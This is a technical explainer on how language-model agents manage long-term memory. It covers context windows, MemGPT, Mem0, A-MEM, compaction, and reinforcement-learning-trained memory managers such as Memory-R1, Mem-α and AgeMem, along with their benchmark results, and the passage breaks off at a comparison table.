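# Language-model agents trained to decide what enters their long-term memory

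## How a language-model agent stores information and learns from reward

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent runs such a program in a loop. The model receives a message, a file or the output of a tool, produces an action such as a reply or a piece of code, and then receives the result. The model itself does not change between steps, so anything it needs to know about earlier steps must be given to it again as text. Most agents therefore have some form of memory, and in many of them the model chooses what to store. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to make this choice by rewarding them when the memory they produce leads to good results later.

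### The context window and what lies outside it

A language model can read only a limited span of text at one time, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, everything in a request counts toward the limit: the instructions, all earlier messages, documents, tool results and the text the model is still writing. The flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. OpenAI's largest current model has almost the same capacity, 1,050,000 tokens, according to TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

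Few people type enough in a chat to fill the context window, but an agent can fill it by working, because each file it opens and each test it runs adds text to the history. Anthropic describes its model Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improving its results with its own notes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. An assistant that serves one person for a year reaches the same limit more slowly.

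A long history causes problems well before it fills the context window. The agent sends the whole history to the model again on every turn, and those tokens cost money. Accuracy also falls as the text grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the drop in GPT-4o, then a leading model. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it saw only the conversations that held the evidence, and 61% when those conversations were part of a history of about 115,000 tokens. Newer models may lose much less accuracy, though Anthropic still warns of the effect in its documentation.

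One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation when the window is nearly full and the summary replaces the original text. Similarly, some agents keep a running summary, a text of limited length that the model rewrites at every step. The other remedy is a memory store, which is text outside the window that the agent can read back later. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and the model writes a note. On Thursday, the software inserts that note into a new conversation before the user's first message.

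An agent can hold information in its model's weights, its context window or a memory store. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge in them is available in every conversation, but Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that it is hard to inspect or delete and expensive to update. Text in the context window takes effect immediately and is lost when the conversation ends or a summary replaces it. Text in a memory store lasts, and a person can read and correct it, but it affects an answer only after it is copied back into the context window.

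The trained systems in the coming sections use both the weights and the store. Training a model to manage memory adjusts its weights so that it learns which information to keep. The facts about any particular user remain in the store.

### One fact, from conversation to answer

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a stored fact into formation, evolution and retrieval. Du describes much the same cycle as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and puts it into two equations:

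$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, uses *R* to read from its memory *M*, and chooses an action *a* in light of its goals *g*. The function *U* then produces the next state of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. *U* can append entries, merge them, resolve contradictions between them or delete them. What the agent writes now shapes its later actions, which in turn determine what it writes next.

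*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A user named Andrew mentions in conversation that he has adopted a dog named Buddy. The system extracts this fact and passes it to the memory manager, the model (or the role played by a model) that decides what to write, change or delete. The manager adds an entry recording that Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy.

Some sessions later, Andrew says he has adopted another dog, named Scout. The system retrieves stored entries related to this new fact and shows the manager both the entries and the fact. The manager could add a second entry, combine the two facts into one entry (called consolidation), delete the old entry, or do nothing. In the researchers' example, an untrained manager wrongly treated the new fact as a correction of the old one, so it deleted the entry about Buddy and stored one about Scout.

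Now somebody asks how many dogs Andrew has. A retriever, the search component, selects the stored entries that seem most relevant, and the reader, the model that answers, receives those entries and the question. If the manager combined the facts, the reader can answer "two". If the manager deleted Buddy, the reader will answer "one". It can't detect the mistake, because its input is the same whether the manager deleted a dog or Andrew never mentioned it. Du remarks that such failures are silent. Bad memory management produces only a slightly worse answer, with no error message. Game theorists have long studied agents that forget something they once knew, a condition called imperfect recall.

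The wrong answer also does not show which component failed. If the manager had kept a separate entry for each dog but the retriever had returned only the one about Scout, the reader would still have answered "one".

The commercial assistant ChatGPT also showed this kind of overwriting. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people chat with ChatGPT over three to six sessions and then ask it questions in a new session. Running on GPT-4o, it answered 58% of 97 questions correctly. The same model scored 92% when it could read the full conversations. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on, whereas Coze, a rival assistant, often failed to record things that users had mentioned only indirectly. These results are for 2024 software, but the comparison isolates memory well because both scores came from the same underlying model.

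### Rules, instructions and training

Someone or something has to choose between adding, combining, deleting and doing nothing. Du sorts systems by how they make that choice.

The simplest agents manage memory with fixed rules. For example, a programmer might write code that summarizes the conversation every few turns or deletes records after a set number of days. Such rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't take content into account. A rule that always replaces an older entry on a subject with a newer one would correctly update Andrew's address when he moves, but it would also erase the record of his first dog when he gets a second.

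In other systems, the designers describe the memory operations in a prompt and let the model decide when to use them. MemGPT, an influential system from 2023, works this way. A capable model can store a fact about a second dog without treating it as a contradiction of the first. The quality of the memory depends on how well the designers write the instructions and how well the model follows them. These systems don't connect an edit with the answer it leads to weeks later, so the model doesn't learn from its mistakes, however often it repeats them.

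In training by reward, developers adjust how likely the model is to choose each memory operation according to how things turned out. The operations can be the same as before. According to Du, trained models develop tactics that nobody wrote down, such as summarizing before the context window is full. Training on long tasks takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to explain why a trained model deleted one entry and kept another. A single system often mixes the methods. For example, Yan and colleagues train the manager and the reader but fetch entries with an ordinary similarity search.

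### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it try actions and scoring the results. The agent's policy determines which action it chooses in its current situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, since the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the preceding text, including a command to delete a memory entry. An episode is one run of a task from beginning to end. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, for example 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

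Outcome rewards suit memory training because nobody has to mark individual edits, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical. Their manager edits the memory store, a reader with fixed weights answers a question from the edited store, and the manager's reward is based on the correctness of that answer.

Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. But successful compared with what? A reward of 1 carries little information if the model always gets the question right. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the second model. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each attempt *i* in a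 group of *G* receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their average. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take four attempts at the moment when Andrew mentions Scout, with a later question about how many dogs he has:

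| Attempt | Edit | Store afterwards | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update the Buddy entry | Andrew adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout | Two | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Delete the Buddy entry, add a new one | Andrew adopted a dog named Scout | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Do nothing | Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy | One | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Update the Buddy entry | Andrew adopted another dog, Scout | One | 0 | −0.58 |

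The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The first attempt, which succeeded, gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Attempts 1 and 4 chose the same operation and differed only in the words they wrote, so the training acts on the wording of an entry as well as on the choice to edit it. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

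Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes great weight. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts, and a single correct answer in such a group would have an advantage of about 7.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the hardest problems, where only a few attempts succeed, can therefore give a strong training signal.

At the other extreme, all attempts in a group earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the question in the example were whether Andrew has a dog, all four stores would support the answer "yes", all four rewards would be 1, and training would not correct the deletion of Buddy. Even a capable manager would get no training signal to keep the first dog if it saw only questions like this.

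The dog may be missing from memory for other reasons. The store may have no room for it, in which case better training could at most change which fact is lost. Or the designers may subtract from the reward for every stored entry, so that leaving Buddy out can earn a higher reward. All of these causes look the same to the reader, but they need different repairs: more space, better training questions, or a different reward.

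Long episodes make it harder to work out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a reward, a problem called credit assignment. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes fifty memory edits and then answers one question correctly, training reinforces all fifty, including the careless ones. Credit assignment is especially hard for memory because an entry may only be useful long after the agent writes it.

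### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Much of the evidence about these systems comes from two tests of conversational memory. One is LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. It consists of long conversations between pairs of simulated people with invented personalities and life events. Human annotators checked and edited the conversations. Researchers commonly use ten of them, with 1,540 questions. *ContextFact* (2026) sorts these questions into those about single facts, facts spread over several parts of a conversation, dates and the order of events, and links to general knowledge.

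LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions. Each comes with its own history of chats between a user and an AI assistant, about 115,000 tokens long in the smaller version and 1.5 million in the larger. The questions test whether a system can recall details, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, recognize that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer.

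LoCoMo and LongMemEval both have weaknesses that affect how their scores should be read. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers. The language model acting as judge also accepted up to 63% of the deliberately wrong answers that the auditors gave it. A lead of two or three points on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. The histories are also short compared with current context windows. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) puts the average LoCoMo conversation at about 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of a million-token window, and penfieldlabs objects that even the smaller version of LongMemEval tests the context window more than memory.

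That objection is fair when a system may read the whole history at once, but it is weaker when the system receives the sessions one by one and has to answer from what it stored. Short histories are even useful in the second case, because experimenters can give the full text to the same model and see how much information the memory lost. This is harder with the larger LongMemEval histories, which at a million tokens or more fill or overflow the context windows of the leading models.

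## Agents instructed to edit their own memory: MemGPT and its successors

In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens at a time, enough for about 140 chat messages. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets such a model work with longer histories by giving it functions that move text into and out of its context window. The idea comes from virtual memory. A computer can run programs that need more working memory than it has, because the operating system moves data to the disk and fetches it back when a program needs it. MemGPT uses the context window as the working memory and two databases as the disk.

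### How MemGPT works

The text the model reads at each step has three parts. The first is a set of fixed instructions that explain the memory system. The second is the working context, a block of limited size for key facts about the user and the character the agent is playing. This block changes only when the model calls a function to edit it. The third is a queue of recent messages, including warnings from the software and the results of function calls. The queue begins with a summary of older messages that no longer fit.

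Two databases are kept outside the context window. The software automatically saves every message the agent receives or produces to the first, called recall storage. The second, archival storage, holds text of any length that the model decides to save or that a developer loads in advance. The model has to search the databases to use them, and it gets the results one page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.

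The software also tracks how full the window is. At a set level, for example 70%, it adds a warning to the queue so that the model can copy important information into the working context or archival storage. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. A detail from the first week then stays in the window only if the model has saved it elsewhere in the window or every new summary repeats it. The original message is still in recall storage, but the model has to search for it.

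The software treats the model's output as function calls. It checks each call, runs it and shows the model the result, or an error if, for example, the working context is full. The model can add a flag to a call to request another turn immediately, so it can search, read a second page of results and edit its memory before replying.

As an illustration, suppose the working context contains the line "Andrew lives in Boston", and Andrew writes that he has just moved to Denver.

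1. The software saves the message in recall storage, adds it to the queue and runs the model.
2. The model calls the function for replacing text, with "Andrew lives in Boston" as the old text and "Andrew lives in Denver" as the new text. It adds the flag for another turn.
3. The software makes the edit and adds a confirmation to the queue.
4. The model runs again, with Denver now in its working context, and replies to Andrew. This time it leaves out the flag, so the software waits for the next message.

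If Andrew asks months later where he used to live, the working context no longer contains the answer, though a search of recall storage might find an old message that mentions Boston. The software would also have let the model write "Andrew moved from Boston to Denver" in step 2, or make no edit at all.

### Experiments with 2023 models

Packer and colleagues' main conversation test used chats between pairs of people who each played a consistent character. Every pair had five sessions of about a dozen messages. A language model then wrote a question that required remembering the chats, such as where the two had gone for lunch after surfing. Another model judged the answers. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly by itself and 92.5% with MemGPT. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 35.3% to 93.4%, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.7% to 66.9%.

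These gains are large, but the comparison favored MemGPT. The models without it saw only a summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the complete messages. MemGPT's prompt also called for a best guess, whereas the other models had to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information. At the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, the five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's window, but they didn't report GPT-4's score with the full text. The test therefore shows that a searchable record works better than a lossy summary, but it is weak evidence of how well the models chose what to write down.

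A smaller experiment depended more on what the agent chose to store. The agent had to open a new session with a message that drew on what it knew about the other person. With GPT-4, MemGPT's openers scored 0.868 for similarity to the person's character description, while human-written openers scored 0.800. Packer and colleagues found that storing facts in the working context was key to this result.

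In the document experiments, the researchers stored all the information beforehand, so the model only had to find it. One experiment used 50 factual questions and a copy of Wikipedia. Without MemGPT, a model could use only the passages that a search tool ranked highest. MemGPT could keep requesting more pages of results, so its accuracy did not depend on how many passages fit in the context window. However, it often stopped before going through all the results.

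The other document experiment used 140 pairs of random identifiers, in which the answer to one lookup could be the key to the next, up to four levels deep. GPT-3.5 failed completely at one level, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed completely by three. MemGPT with GPT-4 solved the task at every depth, but with the same instructions and the newer GPT-4 Turbo, it began to fail at two levels because the model made too few lookups.

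### Mem0 and A-MEM

Packer and Wooders later founded Letta, a company that develops MemGPT as an open-source framework for building agents. In MemGPT, the model that talks to the user must also decide when to save notes. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) instead moves the note-taking into a separate process that runs after every exchange.

Mem0 works in two phases. In the extraction phase, a model reads the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and lists facts that may be worth keeping. In the update phase, the system finds the ten stored memories most similar to each new fact, and the model chooses one of four operations:

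- ADD stores the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE adds detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP, short for "no operation", leaves the store as it is.

Yan and colleagues later trained a memory manager to choose among the same four operations.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system modeled on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short notes that refer to one another. Each note holds the original text, the time of the interaction and links to other notes. The model adds keywords, tags and a description. The note also has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, which the system uses to compare notes. When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which to link to it. The model may also replace the keywords, tags and descriptions of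 those older notes with new versions, a step that Xu and colleagues call memory evolution. In the released code, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a single model call handles both the linking and the rewriting.

When Andrew, who has a dog named Buddy, mentions a second dog, Scout, a Mem0 manager can delete the memory of Buddy by mistake. In A-MEM, the model can rewrite the Buddy note's keywords, tags and description, perhaps to say that Buddy was the first of two dogs, but the original sentence remains. A bad description can still harm retrieval, because A-MEM uses it along with the original text when searching for notes.

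Chhikara and colleagues compared several systems on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions. Retrieved text chunks are pieces of the original conversation, found by similarity search without a memory manager. The response time is the 95th percentile.

| What the reader received | Tokens per question | Correct answers | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% | 17.1 s |
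| Mem0 with a graph of linked facts | 3,616 | 68.4% | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% | 1.4 s |
| Best setting for retrieved text chunks | up to 512 | 61.0% | 1.9 s |
| Memories written by ChatGPT | 4,437 | 52.9% | 0.9 s |
| A-MEM | 2,520 | 48.4% | 4.4 s |

Mem0 was much faster and cheaper than reading the full conversation, but it lost some of the information needed to answer the questions. The difference between its two versions is too small to mean much, given the errors in LoCoMo's reference answers. A-MEM's low score comes from a run by the developers of a competing system. In Xu and colleagues' own tests with the same model, A-MEM outperformed the full conversation on four of five question types. On the fifth, questions that the conversation did not answer, the full text scored 69 and A-MEM 50 on a measure of word overlap.

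In April 2026, Mem0's developers dropped two of the four operations, update and delete. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key information, and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both cities, so the agent can tell which city "your old neighborhood" refers to.

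Mem0 reports that the redesign raised its score from 71.4% to 92.5% on LoCoMo and from 67.8% to 94.4% on LongMemEval. Some of the improvement comes from changes other than keeping old facts. The developers also improved the search and began storing what the assistant said, and scores on LongMemEval questions about the assistant's statements rose the most, by 52 points. Keeping everything also means that the model reading the memory has to sort out conflicting entries. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new version's lowest category score at a million tokens was 35.7%, for resolving contradictions.

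### Memory files in deployed agents

Many current agents keep their memory in ordinary text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder and six commands for viewing, creating, editing, extending, deleting and renaming files. The developer's software stores the files and carries out the commands. In one of the documentation's examples, Claude replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green", much as a MemGPT agent would edit its working context. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the prompt to look at the folder before doing anything else, record progress and assume that the context window could be reset at any moment.

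Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads two kinds of memory at the start of a session. The first is standing instructions, which people write in files named CLAUDE.md. The second is notes that Claude writes itself about the user, the corrections it has received, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. It saves information that would be useful in a future conversation and skips anything it could work out from the code.

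An index file lists these notes, and each session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first. If Claude writes past the limit, the software saves the text but returns an error message with an instruction to shorten the file, because the next session won't load the excess.

OpenAI has moved more of this work into the background. OpenAI says ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. These memories also went out of date. Since April 2025, a process called dreaming has selected memories from the user's chat history. OpenAI measured factual recall at 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

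Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, works similarly. It turns earlier sessions into memory files in the background, skips short sessions and removes passwords and other secrets. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instruction file. OpenAI's *Memories Pipeline (Core)* (2026), in the Codex code repository, lists the prompt templates for extracting, consolidating and reading memories.

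### Compaction

Agents can save chosen information in memory files, and compaction condenses the rest of a long history into a summary. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* described in May 2026, the software has Claude write a summary when a conversation passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens. Later requests start from the summary without the earlier messages. Under the default prompt, the summary should contain "anything that would be helpful", including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. Developers can replace this prompt, for example to preserve code snippets and technical decisions.

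According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, later versions let developers request a summary at any time, have Claude write it while other work continues, and keep the latest messages word for word. OpenClaw (2026), an open-source agent, also keeps recent messages intact, and its summaries preserve technical identifiers by default.

MemGPT's early warning is also still in use. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compacts the context at 90% of the window by default, after warning the model to save what it needs to memory. The warning matters because a summary can leave out an instruction the agent still has to follow. Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file after compaction, but it may lose an instruction the user gave only in conversation.

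### What guides the choices

A prompt and the model's general training determine what these agents store. Anthropic may well train Claude on tasks that involve memory files, but its documentation for the memory tool doesn't describe any feedback to Claude on whether an entry later helped. If a fact is missing, a size limit may have cut it off or the model may have judged it unimportant, but none of the designs includes a reward for leaving it out.

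Agents do not reliably store what their prompts tell them to store. When Chhikara and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory, they asked it to record dates, but most of the memories it wrote had no dates. It answered 21.7% of the questions about time correctly, compared with 55.5% for Mem0.

According to *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), the Codex agent cites the stored memories it uses, and the software counts the citations. Frequently cited memories rank higher the next time Codex consolidates its files, and neglected ones gradually drop out. But the count doesn't measure how much a memory helped. An outdated command that the agent cites every day would rank above a warning it needed only once, even if that warning had prevented a serious mistake.

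## Training an agent to add, update and delete stored entries

Three research systems, Memory-R1, Mem-α and AgeMem, base a model's rewards on whether its edits to a memory store let a reader answer later questions correctly, instead of on citation counts. They differ in how much of the work they leave to the trained model and in what else they reward.

### Memory-R1

Memory-R1 divides the work between a memory manager and a reader, which Yan and colleagues call the answer agent. An ordinary language model extracts facts from each turn of a conversation. For each fact, the manager chooses one of Mem0's four operations (add, update, delete or do nothing) and writes the text of any new or changed entry.

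The manager's reward depends on how the reader, whose weights stay fixed at this point, answers a later question. The questions come from LoCoMo, and their answers depend on a particular turn of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini builds a temporary store from the earlier turns, and the manager edits it using the new turn. The reward is 1 if the reader's answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

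PPO or GRPO then adjusts the manager. Every attempt uses the same question and reader, so differences in reward come mostly from the edits.

This procedure makes credit assignment fairly easy, because each example centers on a turn that matters to a known question. But a turn with no linked question produces no reward, so the manager gets little practice in deciding which remarks to ignore.

The researchers then hold the manager fixed and train the reader, again rewarding exact matches. The reader receives 60 retrieved entries, 30 about each speaker, and learns to pick out the relevant ones before it answers. When asked whether a man named John lives near a beach or the mountains, the untrained reader answered "mountains". The trained reader first listed two memories of John at the beach and then correctly answered "beach".

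Yan and colleagues used only 152 questions for training. They kept 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing.

### The second dog and the turtles

The example of Andrew's two dogs, Buddy and Scout, comes from a LoCoMo conversation. In the more detailed log of the manager's edits, the store holds two entries about Buddy before Andrew mentions Scout. They record that Andrew adopted Buddy from a shelter and enjoys walking him. The untrained manager deleted both and added an entry about Scout. Its prompt included a rule to delete any memory that a new fact contradicts, and the manager applied this rule even though the new fact contradicted neither entry.

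The trained manager made a single update, changing the adoption entry to read that Andrew had adopted Buddy "and later adopted another dog named Scout". It left the entry about walks unchanged.

In a second example, a woman named Joanna says she would get two turtles if she weren't allergic, and that she has just learned she is allergic to cockroaches too. The untrained manager deleted three entries, including one about how peaceful she finds turtles, and added one about her allergies. The trained manager kept the entry about her fondness for turtles and added the allergy to it. But it wrote that Joanna is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", wrongly classing cockroaches as reptiles. An exact-match reward would discourage this error only if the answer to a training question depended on it.

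### How much the training helped

A language-model judge accepted 62.7% of Memory-R1's answers on LoCoMo when the underlying model was Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 45.7% for Mem0. Yan and colleagues also trained a version to imitate examples written by GPT-5, and it scored 58.8%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, Memory-R1 scored 61.5%, Mem0 53.3% and the imitation-trained version 61.1%. LoCoMo's known errors could easily account for a lead of 0.4 points, so on Qwen, training with a reward did no better than imitation. The leads over Mem0, 17.0 points on Llama and 8.2 on Qwen, are harder to attribute to those errors.

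Much of the gain came from training the reader, which raised the judge's score from 47.8% to 62.7% in a test that isolated its contribution. This training helped more when the store was better, adding 15.8 points when GPT-4o-mini managed the memory and 5.1 points when the weaker Llama model did.

Without further training, Memory-R1 also raised the LongMemEval score from 44.2% to 55.4% with Llama and GRPO. Yan and colleagues used a version of the test containing only the sessions with the evidence, so the manager did not have to find important facts in a long history. On questions about facts that had changed, which depend most directly on good updates, the gain was only 1.3 points with Llama and 6.4 with Qwen.

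Using the judge's verdict as the reward instead of exact matching raised the judge's score for the PPO-trained reader from 57.5% to 63.6%, but also made the reader's answers longer. For example, it gave a full sentence of explanation when asked whether two people had studied together, while the reader trained on exact matches answered "Yes".

### Mem-α

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, argue that a plain list of facts is too simple for material such as long stories or sets of rules. They also point out that Memory-R1's training and test questions come from the same set of fairly short conversations. Their own system has a memory with three components:

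- Core memory is a single paragraph of up to 512 tokens that the reader always sees. The model can change it only by rewriting the whole paragraph.
- Semantic memory is a list of facts, such as who wrote a book.
- Episodic memory is a list of events with the time of each.

The model being trained, a small Qwen3-4B, reads a long text in chunks. After each chunk, it can insert, update or delete entries in the two lists and rewrite the core paragraph. There is no separate extraction step, so it also learns which facts to take from the raw text. After the last chunk, the standard search method BM25 finds entries that share words with each question, and Qwen3-32B, which is not trained, answers the question.

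The reward for the edits at step *t* has four terms:

$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

The first, *r*₁, is the score for answering questions from the final memory. For most tasks this is the share of correct answers, and for book summaries it is the share of important keywords that the summary contains. The second, *r*₂, is the share of the step's function calls that ran without error.

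The third term rewards compactness:

$$r_3 = 1 - \frac{l_m}{l_c}$$

Here *l*ₘ is the length of the final memory and *l*꜀ is the length of the original text. An empty memory scores 1, and a memory as long as the original scores 0.

The fourth term, *r*₄, is the share of the step's operations that Qwen3-32B judges to be valid. For example, the judge rejects a core memory that contains only a placeholder, and it checks that episodic entries describe an event and when it happened. Its instructions don't include checking whether an entry is accurate.

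The first and third terms depend on the finished memory, so they have the same value at every step. The other two are specific to each step. In the main experiments, β was 0.05 and γ was 0.1.

The compactness term counts for little at this setting. Suppose the original text has 20,000 tokens and there are 100 questions. One more correct answer adds 0.01 to the reward. Cutting 4,000 tokens from the memory raises *r*₃ by 0.2, which also adds 0.01 after multiplication by β, so one correct answer offsets a cut of 4,000 tokens. With β at 0.4, the highest value that Wang and colleagues tried, it would offset a cut of only 500 tokens. Raising β to 0.2 lowered the average score from 0.642 to 0.525.

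The judge's term has a small weight, but when the researchers removed it, the average score fell to 0.543, and they report that the memories became disorganized.

### What Mem-α learned

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 562 examples that included documents, conversations, book chapters and sentences with category labels. Training took three days on 32 H100 processors. On validation data of the same kinds, the model averaged 0.389 before training and 0.642 afterward with the same memory design. GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model that had no special training, scored 0.517.

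Before training, the small model stored too little. Its memories averaged 3,900 tokens, compared with 7,900 after training. In a conversation about noise in condos, it left the core memory empty and reduced several pieces of advice to one general statement. It left things out because it had never learned to use this kind of memory well, not because a reward had encouraged it to. Training corrected much of the problem.

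The training texts averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens, but the trained model also worked on texts of up to 474,000 tokens. Its average score on these longer texts was 0.592. A simpler method, which searched the original text and gave the reader the two best-matching chunks, scored 0.502, but it beat the trained model on questions adapted from LongMemEval, 0.581 to 0.520.

Wang and colleagues excluded tasks in which new information contradicts old, because they found no realistic tests of this. Mem-α's results are therefore good evidence that training can improve what a model writes down, but weak evidence that it can teach a model when to replace or delete an outdated fact.

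### AgeMem

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, describe AgeMem, which has no separate manager. The model that works on the task also edits the memory store and controls its own context window. It has six tools:

- **Add**, **update** and **delete** change entries in the store.
- **Retrieve** copies the entries most similar to a search query into the context window.
- **Summary** replaces part of the conversation with a shorter version.
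- **Filter** removes messages that are similar to a description the model writes.

At each turn, the model reasons in writing and then either calls tools or gives its final answer. The same policy generates the tool calls and the answers as text, so a single reward can train both.

Each training episode has three stages:

1. The agent meets useful facts in a casual conversation and can store them. It doesn't yet know what the question will be.
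2. The software clears the context window but keeps the store. It then sends distracting messages that have nothing to do with the question, which the agent can filter out or summarize.
3. The agent receives the question, retrieves what it needs and answers.

Clearing the context window after the first stage removes the original conversation, so the agent must rely on the store. The facts and questions come from HotpotQA, whose questions each require information from several Wikipedia passages.

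The agent attempts each task eight times, and GRPO applies each attempt's advantage to every step in all three stages, including the first decision to store a fact. This signal is coarse. *Mem-T* (2026) instead gives more specific credit to stored entries that contribute to a successful answer.

### AgeMem's reward

The reward for a whole episode combines three scores and any penalties. Yu and colleagues describe the task score as dominant, but in their experiments all three had equal weight:

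$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{task}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{context}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{memory}} + P$$

The task score is a language-model judge's rating of the answer from 0 to 1, or −1 if the agent gives no answer.

The context score is the average of three parts. The first is higher when the agent uses less of its token budget. The second is 1 if the agent summarizes or filters before the window overflows. The third is 1 if key terms from the question, such as names and dates, are still in the context when the agent answers.

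The memory score is also an average of three parts. The first is the share of stored entries that a language model rates as high quality, given the question and the expected answer. The second is 1 if the agent performs any update or deletion. The third is a language model's rating of how relevant the retrieved entries are to the question.

*P* subtracts 1 if the agent exceeds the allowed number of turns and 0.5 if it exceeds the token budget.

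Under these weights, a perfect answer adds 0.33 to the reward, while a single update or deletion adds 0.11 whether or not it improves the store, so AgeMem can reward needless edits. Edits were still rare after training. Qwen2.5-7B made 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions per episode, and Qwen3-4B made 0.34 and 0.22. Adding new entries remained far more common.

The storage part of the score has a different side effect. An agent that stores one useful fact gets full marks, but also storing a fact unrelated to the coming question can halve its score. An assistant in everyday use doesn't know which questions are coming, and it might later need the unrelated fact.

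### AgeMem's results

Yu and colleagues trained AgeMem only on HotpotQA and tested it on five benchmarks, including science experiments and household tasks in a simulated home. With Qwen2.5-7B, AgeMem averaged 42.0 after training and 33.4 with the same tools but no training. Mem0, the best of the rival systems, averaged 37.1. With Qwen3-4B, AgeMem averaged 54.3 after training and 45.6 before.

When the researchers gave the rival systems the same context tools and reinforcement learning, most of AgeMem's lead disappeared. A-MEM's score across three benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 41.7, close to AgeMem's 43.7. The training and context tools together therefore seem to matter more than AgeMem's particular design.

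The extra reward terms improved the answers only modestly. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, the full reward raised the HotpotQA score from 0.509 to 0.544 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.546 to 0.555 with Qwen3-4B. Ratings of the stored memories improved more, from 0.415 to 0.605 with Qwen3-4B, which is less surprising because the full reward includes a similar rating.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows a questionable deletion. A user's preferred study session changes from 60 to 120 minutes, and the trained agent updates the entry, noting the old value. When the user confirms the new length, the agent deletes this entry and writes a new one without the old value. Yu and colleagues present this as good maintenance. It does keep the memory tidy, but the agent can no longer look up how long the sessions used to be. Mem0's developers stopped deleting old facts for much the same reason.

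### The three rewards compared

| | Memory-R1's manager | Mem-α | AgeMem |
|---|---|---|---|
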